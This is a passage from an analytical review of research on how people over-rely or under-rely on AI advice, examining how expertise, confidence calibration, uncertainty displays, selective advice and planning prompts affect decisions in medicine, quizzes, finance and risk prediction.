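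*The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) compared 116 people with and without university training in entomology, the study of insects. Participants reviewed 40 pictures of insects and similar animals, each with a label from a simulated classifier and a highlighted region that supposedly explained it. Only 19 of the labels were correct. Some participants saw all the correct labels first and others saw all the wrong ones first. They rated their trust in the classifier after every five pictures.

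Trained participants who saw the wrong labels first trusted the classifier least on average. Trained participants who saw the correct labels first changed their trust more than any other group. Novices trusted the classifier whichever labels came first. Nourani and colleagues concluded that novices over-relied on it because they couldn't detect its errors.

The experiment measured trust, though, and participants never had to choose between their own answer and the classifier's. The low average trust among trained people who saw the errors first is not necessarily a bias, since they may have noticed how bad the classifier was. Someone whose ratings always matched the classifier's accuracy so far would have averaged about 17% over the eight ratings in that order, compared with 80% in the other.

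Evidence from chest X-rays fits the claim less well. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Gaube and colleagues as an example of physicians over-relying on AI, the error the claim would lead us to expect from novices.

Part of the apparent difference between experts and novices may come from how researchers measure reliance. Suppose an AI is right on 80% of yes-or-no cases, an expert on 90% and a novice on 60%, with independent errors. The expert is right in 69% of their disagreements with the AI, while the novice is right in only 27% of theirs. If neither can tell which disagreements are the exceptions to this pattern, the expert should always keep their own answer and the novice should always follow the AI.

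By Schemmer and colleagues' ratios, the expert would still have a RAIR of 0 for rejecting every piece of correct advice, and the novice an RSR of 0 for accepting every piece of wrong advice. The expert would appear to under-rely on the AI and the novice to over-rely on it, although both are making the best use of what they know.

### Counts from medical studies

Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies, published up to May 2025, of health professionals using AI. Expertise was the factor examined most often, in 34 of the studies. Those 34 did not all measure the same outcome, so the counts below cover only some of them.

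| Finding | Studies |
|---|---|
| AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts about equally | 9 |
| AI improved experts' performance more | 2 |
| AI improved non-experts' performance more | 6 |
| Experts agreed with the AI less often than non-experts | 5 |
| Expertise had no clear relation to how people acted on the AI's advice | 5 |

In about half of the studies, experts and non-experts benefited about equally, but in most of the studies that found a difference, non-experts benefited more. This count weights every study equally, and some studies may have had too few participants to detect a real difference. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinics.

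Four of the five studies of attitudes found that experts trusted the AI less or considered it less helpful. Someone who agrees with an AI less often may be rejecting its mistakes, so this does not mean that the experts under-relied on it. Two studies found that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice.

However, experience does not guarantee that people will notice wrong advice. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong AI suggestions misled even very experienced readers of mammograms. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) report in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* that a 2020 study by Tschandl and colleagues found wrong AI advice could also mislead experienced clinicians diagnosing skin cancer.

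### Dermatologists who kept their own answers

Between June and September 2023, Küper and colleagues tested 223 dermatologists with 0 to 50 years of experience (about 15 on average). Each dermatologist judged 24 photographs of skin lesions by placing a slider between 0 (certainly benign) and 100 (certainly malignant). They then saw simulated AI advice on the same scale and could move the slider. The researchers told them the AI was 80% accurate, and it was right on 19 of the 24 lesions.

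The dermatologists were right on 63.9% of cases before seeing the AI's advice and 64.9% after. If they had followed every recommendation, they would have been right on 79%. The published counts show what happened when either the AI's advice or the dermatologist's first answer was right, but not both.

| | AI right, first answer wrong | AI wrong, first answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,384 | 569 |
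| Answer went from wrong to right | 139 (10%) | – |
| Answer went from right to wrong | – | 82 (14%) |

The dermatologists moved the slider slightly further towards correct advice than towards incorrect advice, and Küper and colleagues conclude from this that they relied more on correct advice. But the average weight of advice rounds to 0.1 in both cases, and nothing in the table indicates that the dermatologists recognised which advice was correct.

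The scoring makes these percentages hard to compare. An answer counted as right only if the slider was above 60 for a malignant lesion or no higher than 40 for a benign one. A dermatologist who moved from 65 to 55 after wrong advice about a malignant lesion therefore went from right to wrong. One who moved from 20 to 55 after correct advice about the same lesion moved much further but was still counted as wrong. The 10% figure probably understates how much the correct advice influenced people.

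More experienced dermatologists trusted the AI less and gave its advice less weight. They accepted correct advice less often, but kept more of their right answers when the advice was wrong. Their lower trust accounted for part of the reduction in weight, only about 1 percentage point for every ten years of experience.

Years of experience did not correlate significantly with accuracy before or after the advice. So the more experienced dermatologists relied on themselves more without being measurably more accurate. They also tended to be more confident, judging by how close they placed the slider to either end. The advice improved accuracy by 0.7 percentage points among those with up to five years of experience and by 1.1 points among the rest, but the difference was not significant.

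The task may have hidden some of the value of experience. Participants saw only a photograph of the lesion, so they couldn't ask the patient how long it had been growing. The AI's recommendation came without reasons they could check. Participants were also unpaid.

### Physicians learning from outcomes

The dermatologists found out which recommendations were right only after they had finished. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians could discover an AI's errors when they saw the outcome of every decision immediately.

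Two online experiments had 105 and 118 participants, all of whom reported that they worked as doctors. Participants treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive, but the labels had no relation to how well the drug worked. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

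| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with and without the drug | 70% and 20% | 70% and 70% |
| Correct effectiveness rating | 50 | 0 |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

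In the first experiment, the labels led doctors to withhold a useful drug. On average, about 14 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients would recover with the treatment they received, compared with 21 if all 30 had received the drug. In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, but doctors rated it as at least moderately effective for both groups.

The doctors' treatment choices limited what they could learn. In the first experiment, they treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, leaving only about three untreated for comparison. Their ratings of the drug for this group were close to 70 in both experiments, so they may have judged it by how many treated patients recovered. But a lack of untreated patients can't explain all their errors. In the second experiment, they left about 19 "less sensitive" patients untreated, roughly 70% of whom recovered, and still gave the drug an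 average rating of 47.

Because the disease was invented, the doctors couldn't use their knowledge of real diseases. The experiments tested whether medical training and experience help people learn from outcomes. Members of the public made similar errors in a 2025 study by the same researchers, but the comparison is rough because that study didn't describe the labels as coming from an AI. Vinas and colleagues point out that medical training encourages doctors to follow established classification systems, which is usually sensible. No group received the same labels from a human colleague, so the results don't show that doctors defer to AI in particular.

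### Skilled quiz players

Gor and colleagues studied 23 experienced quiz players in nine teams at two tournaments. Each team chose two AI teammates at a time from 16 systems that volunteers had built from language models such as GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. On some questions, the team agreed on a first answer, saw both AIs' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

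The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4% of the time. The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time. A team that always picked the better AI answer for each question would have scored 77.6%, so the teams achieved complementarity.

Under-reliance, where a team kept a wrong first answer although at least one AI had provided the right one, was 3.9%. Over-reliance, where a team gave up a right first answer for a wrong AI answer, was 1.7%. Both rates are approximate because the number of cases behind them adds up to more than the 1,440 decisions the researchers report.

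| | Under-reliance | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 3.9% | 1.7% |
| Team confident in its first answer | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| Team unsure | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| At least one AI agreed with the first answer | 64.5% | 0.5% |
| Neither AI agreed with it | 2.0% | 12.9% |

The overall rates are low partly because teams were unsure or had no answer in about half of the cases, and in those cases they adopted an AI's answer 96% of the time. When teams were confident but wrong, they missed correct advice much more often.

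Many of the teams' errors came after an AI agreed with their wrong answer. In 31 cases, one AI repeated the team's wrong answer while the other gave the right one, and the team kept its wrong answer in 20 of them. These 20 cases account for about half of the under-reliance in the tournaments.

Teams that were better at answering questions were not better at using AI. Moderately skilled teams had the best balance between under-reliance and over-reliance. Some strong teams relied on the AI too little, and some weak teams relied on it too much. With only nine teams, this pattern could be due to chance. Gor and colleagues also report a calibration gap of 8% for high-skill players and 22% for low-skill players, but they don't explain how they calculated it. If the figures are sound, skilled players may know their own accuracy better without knowing the AI's any better.

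The players' knowledge helped them recognise right answers they hadn't thought of. When the two AIs disagreed and the team changed its answer, the players used their own knowledge to choose about three-quarters of the time, and 91% of those choices were right. They seldom relied on the AIs' confidence scores, and when they did, only 55% of their choices were right. These figures exclude cases where neither the team nor the AIs had the right answer.

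Experience with the AI teammates may also have helped. When the AIs disagreed, teams' success at picking the right answer rose from 27% to 75% as the tournaments went on. The questions had different themes in each round, so some of this improvement may not have come from learning about the AIs.

### People who consider themselves experts

The abstention experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues measured perceived expertise directly. Abstention means an AI withholds advice in some cases, for example when its answer would probably be wrong. The 455 participants made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. Each decision had two good options, and the AI always recommended one of them, with an explanation the researchers had generated using Claude Sonnet 4.5.

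One group received advice on every decision. For the other group, the AI displayed "No advice available" on two decisions chosen at random from the third through the sixth. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option. They classified the 115 people with the highest self-rated financial skill as perceived experts.

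| | Advice every time | Advice sometimes withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

When people always received advice, those who considered themselves experts switched their choices about half as often as others did. Withholding some of the advice made these self-perceived experts more willing to accept the rest, while other people's willingness declined slightly but not significantly. The effect of withholding advice depended on how expert people thought they were, but not on how good their first choices were.

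Perceived experts who received constant advice seem to have grown less willing to accept it over time. When their first choice was poor, they switched in 57% of cases early in the experiment and 41% later. Among perceived experts in the group where the AI sometimes abstained from giving advice, the rate rose from 61% to 67%. These figures come from only 182 answers.

Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that perceived experts tire of comparing every recommendation with their own view. Perceived experts did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes withheld advice, but the reduced effort explained only about 2 of the 15 percentage points by which their acceptance rose. In the group that always received advice, the AI twice recommended the other good option to people who might already have made a good choice, and such needless contradictions could have made them less willing to accept its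 advice. The researchers found no sign of this, although they had few perceived experts to test it on.

A similar decline can happen at work. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a 2022 field study by Lebovitz and colleagues, in which radiologists in two of three hospital departments stopped using AI results in their final judgements because the results took too much effort to evaluate.

In the abstention experiment, accepting advice could never make a decision worse, so the results don't show whether withholding some advice would also make perceived experts more likely to accept bad advice. And when these participants had already chosen one of the good options, rejecting the AI's alternative had no downside.

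### AI literacy

There is less evidence about AI literacy, and it doesn't show a clear benefit. Among the few medical studies of AI knowledge that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, one found that people more familiar with AI rated it more useful. But knowledge of AI had no effect on performance in one study and was associated with worse performance in another. In the dermatologist experiment, neither interest in technology nor confidence in handling it significantly affected trust or reliance.

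Some earlier findings suggest that general knowledge about AI may make people more comfortable with it without helping them find its mistakes. In the ChatGPT study by Fernandes and colleagues, people with higher AI literacy overestimated their results more. In the experiment by Rismani and colleagues, people who learned how a writing assistant worked accepted more of its flawed suggestions.

### Why the results conflict

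Domain experts can know the task better than other users without knowing the model any better. Their task knowledge helps them judge advice when they can check it against the case. Quiz players could compare an AI's answer with the clues in the question and often easily recognise one that fitted. The dermatologists had only a photograph and a number, so when they disagreed with the AI, they had little to check its advice against except their own first impression.

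Information about the model's uncertainty may help people with domain knowledge calibrate their confidence. In *Combining Uncertainty Information With AI Recommendations Supports Calibration With Domain Knowledge* (Subramanian et al., 2023), participants identified plants and animals with help from an image classifier. Those who reported more knowledge of the subject were appropriately less confident when they also saw the classifier's probability for each label. Participants rated their own knowledge, so this result may partly reflect perceived expertise.

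Researchers also use "expert" for very different people. Experts in the insect study had taken at least one year of university courses, while those in the finance experiment were people who thought highly of their own skills. In medical studies, a junior doctor can count as an expert when compared with students and as a novice when compared with specialists. If perceived expertise makes people less willing to accept advice and real expertise helps them recognise errors, a study that mixes the two can find an effect in either direction.

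A result can also reverse depending on how accurate the AI is compared with the expert. Suppose an expert is right on 85% of cases and follows the AI in 20% of disagreements, while a novice is right on 65% of cases and follows it in 70% of disagreements. Neither can tell when the AI is right. The table shows how accurate each would be with two different AIs.

| | AI right on 75% of cases | AI right on 95% of cases |
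|---|---|---|
| Expert with AI | 83% | 87% |
| Novice with AI | 72% | 86% |
| AI alone | 75% | 95% |

With the weaker AI, the expert does 2 percentage points worse than without it, which researchers could call over-reliance. With the stronger AI, the same expert does 8 points worse than the AI alone and appears to under-rely. The novice gains from both AIs and does almost as well as the expert when using the stronger one.

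In a study by Goh and colleagues, which Jackson and colleagues describe, access to a chatbot based on a large language model did not improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the chatbot did better on the task than they did. Physicians who had learned to trust their own judgement over weaker systems would have no reason to change their habits until they found out that this one was more accurate.

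## What happens when the missing knowledge is supplied

If people follow an AI in the wrong cases because they lack some knowledge, supplying it should improve their decisions. Researchers have tested this by giving people feedback on their own confidence, showing them how uncertain an AI is, and describing what people and AI systems each do well. Others have redesigned the system so that users need to know less.

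Some of these interventions raise accuracy, but that may only mean that people agree more often with an AI that is usually right.

### Better judgement or more agreement

Let $q$ be the share of yes-or-no cases in which the AI is right, $h$ the share of its right recommendations that people follow, and $f$ the share of its wrong ones that they follow. The rate of over-reliance is then $f$, and the rate of under-reliance is $1-h$. People's final accuracy is

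$$qh + (1-q)(1-f)$$

If $h$ and $f$ both rise by the same amount $x$, accuracy changes by $(2q-1)x$. With an AI that is right on 75% of cases, people who agree with it 10 percentage points more often, both when it is right and when it is wrong, gain 5 percentage points of accuracy. The table uses invented figures to compare this gain with a real improvement in judgement.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Accuracy if the AI is right on 75% | Accuracy if the AI is right on 50% |
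|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 70% | 50% | 65% | 60% |
| After, with more agreement | 80% | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| After, with better judgement | 75% | 45% | 70% | 65% |

With the more accurate AI, both interventions raise accuracy to 70%, so researchers can't tell them apart by accuracy alone. They can do so by measuring over-reliance and under-reliance separately, or by using an AI that is right half the time, because agreeing with it more often doesn't raise accuracy.

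### Knowledge of oneself

In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested whether people rely on an AI more appropriately when their confidence matches their accuracy. In three studies, online participants read eight facts about a person, such as age, occupation and weekly working hours, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year.

The first study looked for a link between self-confidence and reliance. For each of 20 cases, its 94 participants gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw the recommendation of a simple statistical model (a logistic regression), and then gave a final answer. The model was right on 15 of the 20 cases. People with a larger expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, tended to have higher rates of both over-reliance and under-reliance (rank correlations of 0.34 and 0.40, respectively).

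These correlations don't show that poor calibration causes poor reliance. Ma and colleagues counted every wrong final answer as over-reliance if the AI was wrong and as under-reliance if it was right, whatever the person had answered first. Suppose two people ignore the AI and are always 80% confident, but one is right on 80% of cases and the other on 60%, regardless of whether the AI is right. The second person is worse calibrated and would score higher on both over-reliance and under-reliance, even though neither person used the AI.

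| | ECE | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on 80% of cases | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| Right on 60% of cases | 0.20 | 40% | 40% |

The less accurate person is worse on all three measures, although neither used the AI. Differences in skill could therefore produce the observed correlations.

The researchers also found that when a person and the AI disagreed, the person's final answer was wrong more often if they had been confident in a wrong first answer or unsure of a right one. This supports the idea that self-confidence guides reliance, with people tending to keep the answers they feel sure about and give up the others. But better calibration can't remove every mismatch between confidence and correctness. A perfectly calibrated person who is 60% sure of each of ten answers gets six right, and all six count as right answers given with low confidence.

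The second study compared three ways of calibrating people's confidence in 241 participants who worked without an AI. They first judged ten cases without any calibration method, and the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or calibration. They then judged another 20 cases, for which a control group continued as before and the other groups used the calibration methods.

- One group considered the opposite. Before rating their confidence, they named facts that favoured the other answer and the most likely reason for being wrong.
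- Another group bet up to ten coins on each answer from an account of 200 coins, worth $1.
- A third group received feedback on 20 extra practice cases. They saw the right answer and whether they had been overconfident or underconfident, and afterwards a chart comparing their confidence with their accuracy. They received no feedback on the main cases.

| Method | Accuracy compared with the control group | ECE compared with the control group | Main drawback |
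|---|---|---|---|
| Considering the opposite | Higher | Lower | Higher mental demand |
| Betting | Higher | No significant difference | Needs a system of rewards |
| Feedback | Higher | Lower | Needs extra time and cases with known answers |

Ma and colleagues suspect that betting failed to improve calibration because the stakes were too small. The rules also gave people little reason to bet differently at different levels of confidence. Each coin bet won or lost one coin, so a ten-coin bet had an expected gain of 2 coins for someone who was 60% sure and 8 coins for someone who was 90% sure. Since a smaller bet would have had a smaller expected gain in both cases, anyone who wanted to win as much as possible would have bet all ten coins on every answer they thought more likely right than wrong.

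People were poor judges of whether they needed help calibrating their confidence. The control group was the worst calibrated, but its members rated their confidence as more appropriate than people who had considered the opposite or received feedback rated theirs.

The third study tested whether feedback improved decisions made with AI advice. Of its 117 participants, 57 completed the feedback session and 60 saw only a demonstration of the task. Everyone then judged 20 cases, each shown with the AI's recommendation and confidence.

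| Measure | Group with feedback, compared with the other group |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of first answers | Higher |
| ECE of first answers | Lower |
| Share of disagreements in which people switched | No significant difference |
| Over-reliance | No significant difference |
| Under-reliance | Lower |
| Accuracy in disagreements | No significant difference |
| Final accuracy | Higher |

The overall switching rate did not change significantly, so the higher accuracy doesn't seem to come from people switching to the AI's answer more often. But there is little sign that people became better at choosing between the AI's answer and their own. The feedback group was right on 78% of cases before seeing any advice, already above the AI's 75%. Its final accuracy was higher than the AI's, but not significantly higher than that of its own first answers.

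Practice may explain much of the improvement. The feedback group had seen the right answers to 20 extra cases, so its members could have learned which facts predict income. Better first answers reduce under-reliance on this measure even if people treat advice as before. Accuracy in disagreements depends less on people's unaided skill, and feedback did not significantly change it. The result for over-reliance is less certain because each participant saw only five wrong recommendations. Researchers could isolate the effect of calibration by giving the other group the same practice cases and answers without feedback on confidence. The tutorial by He and colleagues, which also showed people their mistakes, had no significant effect overall.

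Feedback did change how people used confidence. When they disagreed with the AI, they more often chose whichever answer had the higher confidence, their own or the AI's. They made fewer errors than the other group when the AI's confidence was a good guide, and more when it was misleading.

The 20 cases chosen for the first study show why a well-calibrated AI can still mislead people in this way. The AI was right on nine of the ten cases where its confidence was high and six of the ten where it was low. Its confidence was therefore a good guide to whether it was right in 13 cases, the nine it got right with high confidence and the four it got wrong with low confidence, and was misleading in the other seven. Someone who follows the more confident side will usually benefit, but needs other knowledge to recognise those seven cases. Ma and colleagues suggest teaching people about the AI's error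 boundary, the pattern of cases on which it fails.

### Knowledge of the model

Displaying the AI's confidence is a simple way to tell people when it may be wrong. In the first study by Ma and colleagues, 50 participants saw the model's confidence and 44 did not. Those who saw it over-relied on the AI less but under-relied on it more, and the groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that seeing the model's confidence made people more aware that the AI could be wrong, so they relied on it less in general.

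Cabrera and colleagues, cited by Ma and colleagues, gave users a more specific description of an AI's weaknesses by telling them how the model behaved on particular groups of cases. This helped people recognise its failures and rely on it more where it was more accurate. General knowledge of how a system works may not have this effect, and seemed to have the opposite effect in the writing-assistant experiment by Rismani and colleagues.

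A chatbot's answer often contains several claims, and a single confidence figure doesn't show which are doubtful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more detailed information about uncertainty helps. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer that GPT-4o mini, a small language model, had written in advance. Four answers were right and four were wrong. Participants could open links or search the web before making a yes-or-no decision.

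One group saw no information about uncertainty. Another saw a single uncertainty estimate for the whole answer, generated by the model itself. A third saw a diagram that divided the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, with an estimate for each. The last group saw each word shaded according to the probability the model had assigned it, with darker red for less probable words.

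| Uncertainty shown for | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Each argument | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Shading individual words made people agree with the model significantly more often, by about 6 points whether its answer was right or wrong. This reduced under-reliance but increased over-reliance, and accuracy stayed about the same because the model was wrong on half of the questions. If the model had been right on 90% of them and people had behaved the same way, their accuracy would have risen from 79% to 84%. Researchers who looked only at accuracy might then have concluded that the shading helped people spot errors.

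The figure for the whole answer seemed to make people's judgement slightly worse, but the four groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how much their agreement with the model depended on whether it was right.

The probability of a word is also a poor guide to whether a statement is true. A language model may assign "doctor" a low probability only because "physician" would fit equally well, and it may assign a high probability to the words of a false dosage. Some participants used the shading to decide what to check, but the researchers had not selected answers for the quality of their uncertainty estimates, and they note that language models are often overconfident when wrong.

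Showing uncertainty for each argument had little effect on agreement but reduced checking. People who saw these uncertainties opened links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group that saw no uncertainty. They searched the web for 25% of questions, compared with 34%. They were also less confident in their own answers, at 3.96 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.25.

Some of the checks they skipped may have been unnecessary. They ran searches on only 16% of the questions the model got right, compared with 34% of those it got wrong, but their accuracy did not improve. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge an answer's reliability without outside sources, but it may also have made them think someone had already checked the reasoning.

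These effects may not have come from the level of detail alone, because the displays also differed in how they estimated uncertainty and in whether they used a bar, a diagram or coloured text. Even small differences in wording can matter. Villavicencio and colleagues describe work by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

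An AI that combines several kinds of input can also show the conclusion it draws from each. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports an experiment in which 240 people judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or too expensive. GPT-5.1, a language model that can also interpret images, gave one verdict based on the photographs, another on the technical details and a third on both. Its combined verdict was right for 12 of the 16 cars each person saw. Some participants saw only the combined verdict, while others also saw the two separate ones. The researchers expected people to treat a conflict between the separate verdicts as a warning.

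| | Combined verdict only | Separate verdicts also shown |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 41.9% | 35.8% |

Showing the separate verdicts reduced under-reliance but increased over-reliance. Accuracy rose by 2.2 points, which was not a significant improvement.

When the photographs and the technical details led to the same verdict, participants who could see this agreement followed right advice more often (80.0% compared with 70.8%) and rejected wrong advice less often (25.0% compared with 37.5%). When the verdicts conflicted, seeing the conflict made almost no difference.

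The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right on 75% of them both when the verdicts agreed and when they disagreed. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the advice was right, but participants could not have known this. In a real system, agreement might be a useful sign. If both verdicts came from the same model, as they did here, it would still be weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experts, because both verdicts could reflect the same mistake.

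The experiment also tested written explanations. Participants who received both the explanations and the separate verdicts were right 66.9% of the time, compared with 61.8% for those who received neither. The group that received both followed right advice 9.6 points more often, but also followed wrong advice 8.4 points more often. Because the AI was right 75% of the time, following right and wrong advice alike 9 points more often would have raised accuracy by 4.5 points. Almost all of the 5.1-point gain therefore came from following the AI more often rather than more selectively. Both groups remained well below the AI's accuracy.

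### Knowledge of both sides

To decide whether to rely on an AI, people have to compare how likely it is to be right with how likely they are to be right themselves. A confidence figure covers only the AI's likelihood.

In a preregistered experiment, Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Brin (2025) tested whether it helps to supply both kinds of knowledge. Adding only a display of the model's uncertainty to the AI's recommendations improved neither people's understanding of the AI nor the joint performance of people and AI. Another group received the display together with guidance on what people and the AI could each do well. This group kept a right answer when the AI was wrong (correct self-reliance) significantly more often, and joint performance also improved "to some extent".

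The result suggests that people could make better use of uncertainty information when they knew something about their own side of the comparison with the AI. But self-reliance can also improve because people rely less on the AI overall, since someone who never changes an answer never gives up a correct one. Joint performance could improve for the same reason if people are more accurate than the AI. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that people accepted correct advice about as often as before.

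In exploratory analyses, Schäfer and colleagues found that the difficulty and type of case seemed to affect joint performance, but people's skill with numbers and familiarity with the display did not. This suggests that misunderstanding the figures was not the main obstacle.

Ma and colleagues also argue for "dual calibration", which would correct people's confidence in themselves as well as their view of the AI's confidence. Their participants sometimes made wrong final decisions even when their own confidence and the AI's both pointed to the right answer.

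Supplying data knowledge has had mixed results. It improved sales predictions in Balakrishnan and colleagues' experiments, but Kenneth Holstein and colleagues' reminders of missing features did not significantly improve house-price predictions.

### Advice only when it is likely to help

A system can also take over part of the comparison, so that people need to know less about their own accuracy. In Fügener and colleagues' experiment, the AI chose which images to hand to people. In Noti and Chen's *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), the system chose when to give advice, but the person made every final decision.

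The 1,096 participants, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, read descriptions of 50 criminal defendants each and predicted the risk that each defendant would violate the terms of pretrial release, for example by committing another crime. A risk algorithm made the same predictions. The data covered only defendants whom courts had released, so the researchers knew whether each one had violated the terms.

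Noti and Chen had seen a need for selective advice in data from an earlier experiment on the same task. People's first predictions were at least as accurate as the algorithm's in 66% of cases. When a person's first prediction was better than the algorithm's, seeing the algorithm's prediction made theirs worse 32% of the time.

To choose when to give advice, the researchers trained a second model on 6,250 predictions that people had made without advice. The model used the defendant's description, the person's prediction and the algorithm's prediction to estimate whether the algorithm's was likely to be more accurate. In the new experiment, participants in the groups with advice always made their own prediction first. If the system then showed them the algorithm's prediction, they could revise theirs.

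The main score for each prediction was 1 minus the squared error, so a prediction of 30% scored 0.91 if the defendant committed no violation and 0.51 if the defendant committed one. The last row of the table shows a benchmark that no real system could reach, because the researchers used the actual outcomes to decide when to show advice.

| When the system showed advice | Average score | Advice accepted when shown |
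|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| Always | 0.770 | 31% |
| In random cases | 0.755 | 68% |
| When the trained model expected it to help | 0.781 | 74% |
| Whenever the algorithm was in fact closer to the outcome | 0.825 | 72% |

The algorithm alone scored about 0.80. Selective advice brought people closer to that score than constant advice did, even though the selective system gave advice in only 37% of cases.

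A control group received advice in random cases instead of cases selected by the trained model. Like the group with selective advice, it was meant to see advice in only a minority of cases, and it accepted that advice nearly as often, but it scored lower. The benefit of selective advice therefore did not come simply from showing less advice or from people's greater willingness to accept it. People accepted random advice almost as readily as well-chosen advice, which suggests that they had not become much better at judging it themselves.

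People also seem more willing to accept advice when they see it less often. All three groups that were shown advice only some of the time accepted it more than twice as often as the group that always saw it. Wolczynski and colleagues found a similar effect among people who considered themselves experts.

Noti and Chen's definition of helpful advice allows another explanation for the improvement. They counted advice as helpful if the algorithm's prediction was closer than the person's to the outcome, which was either a violation or no violation. About 70% of defendants in the full data set committed no violation. For a typical defendant, the lower of two predictions will therefore be closer to the outcome about 70% of the time, even if the higher one estimates the risk better. Training a model on this definition rewards it for showing advice mainly when the advice is lower than the person's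 prediction.

Some of the improvement with selective advice may have come from people lowering their predictions overall. People given selective advice wrongly predicted a violation for 23% of defendants who committed none, compared with 38% for constant advice, but they missed 51% of actual violations, compared with 42%. If violations were as common among the defendants in the experiment as in the full data set, someone who predicted 30% for every defendant would have scored about 0.79, slightly better than the group with selective advice.

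Noti and Chen also report that selective advice helped people learn. The first predictions of people given selective advice were at least as accurate as the algorithm's in 62% of cases, compared with 58% for people given constant advice and 52% for people given none. But people could have produced a similar result merely by learning to predict lower risks.

### Prompts to plan and check

Another approach is to make people think before they accept an AI's answer. According to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Buçinca and colleagues reduced over-reliance in a 2021 study with "cognitive forcing", which makes advice harder to accept, but people had to put in more effort. Making advice harder to accept may also increase under-reliance, so researchers need to measure both.

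*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts that made people plan before a chatbot wrote a draft. In the experiment, 297 people in the United States wrote two workplace briefs with GPT-5.3, one on a four-day week for city employees and one on hybrid work. For the first brief, about half used an interface that asked for their message, intended reader and desired outcome, then offered choices of analysis, structure and issues to consider. Nobody received these prompts for the second brief.

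| | With planning prompts | Without planning prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on the first brief | 27.8 minutes | 16.4 minutes |
| Mental workload during the first brief (1 to 10) | 4.71 | 3.96 |
| Quality of instructions to the AI for the second brief (0 to 39) | 14.4 | 11.1 |

The planning group wrote better briefs. On a scale from 1 to 4, a language model judge rated their first briefs 0.09 points higher and their second briefs 0.07 points higher. Human raters assessed 117 of the 594 briefs, and the researchers used ten of these to calibrate the judge. In the human ratings of the other 107, the differences were larger, at 0.44 and 0.43 points. The human raters saw the original layout, whereas the judge saw plain text. The briefs written with planning prompts had more visible headings, so presentation may explain some of the difference in the human ratings.

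Kewenig and colleagues did not measure over-reliance or under-reliance. People who planned more carefully may have given the chatbot better instructions and received a better draft without checking it any more closely. The experiment therefore provides evidence about how people direct an AI, but not about whether they recognise its mistakes. The researchers also did not preregister their analysis.

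For the second brief, 119 of the 297 participants gave the chatbot instructions that copied at least half of the task's wording, despite a £20 bonus for the best briefs. Copying was slightly less common among those who had used the planning prompts (37%) than among the others (44%). Many people therefore still left even the planning to the chatbot once the interface no longer included the prompts.

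People may also not want tools that make them plan or check. The planning group produced better briefs than the other group, but felt less in control and rated the AI about a third of a point less helpful on a five-point scale. Kewenig and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2026 experiment by Ghosh and colleagues on AI-generated plans, in which the type of cognitive forcing that most reduced over-reliance was not the one participants found most helpful.
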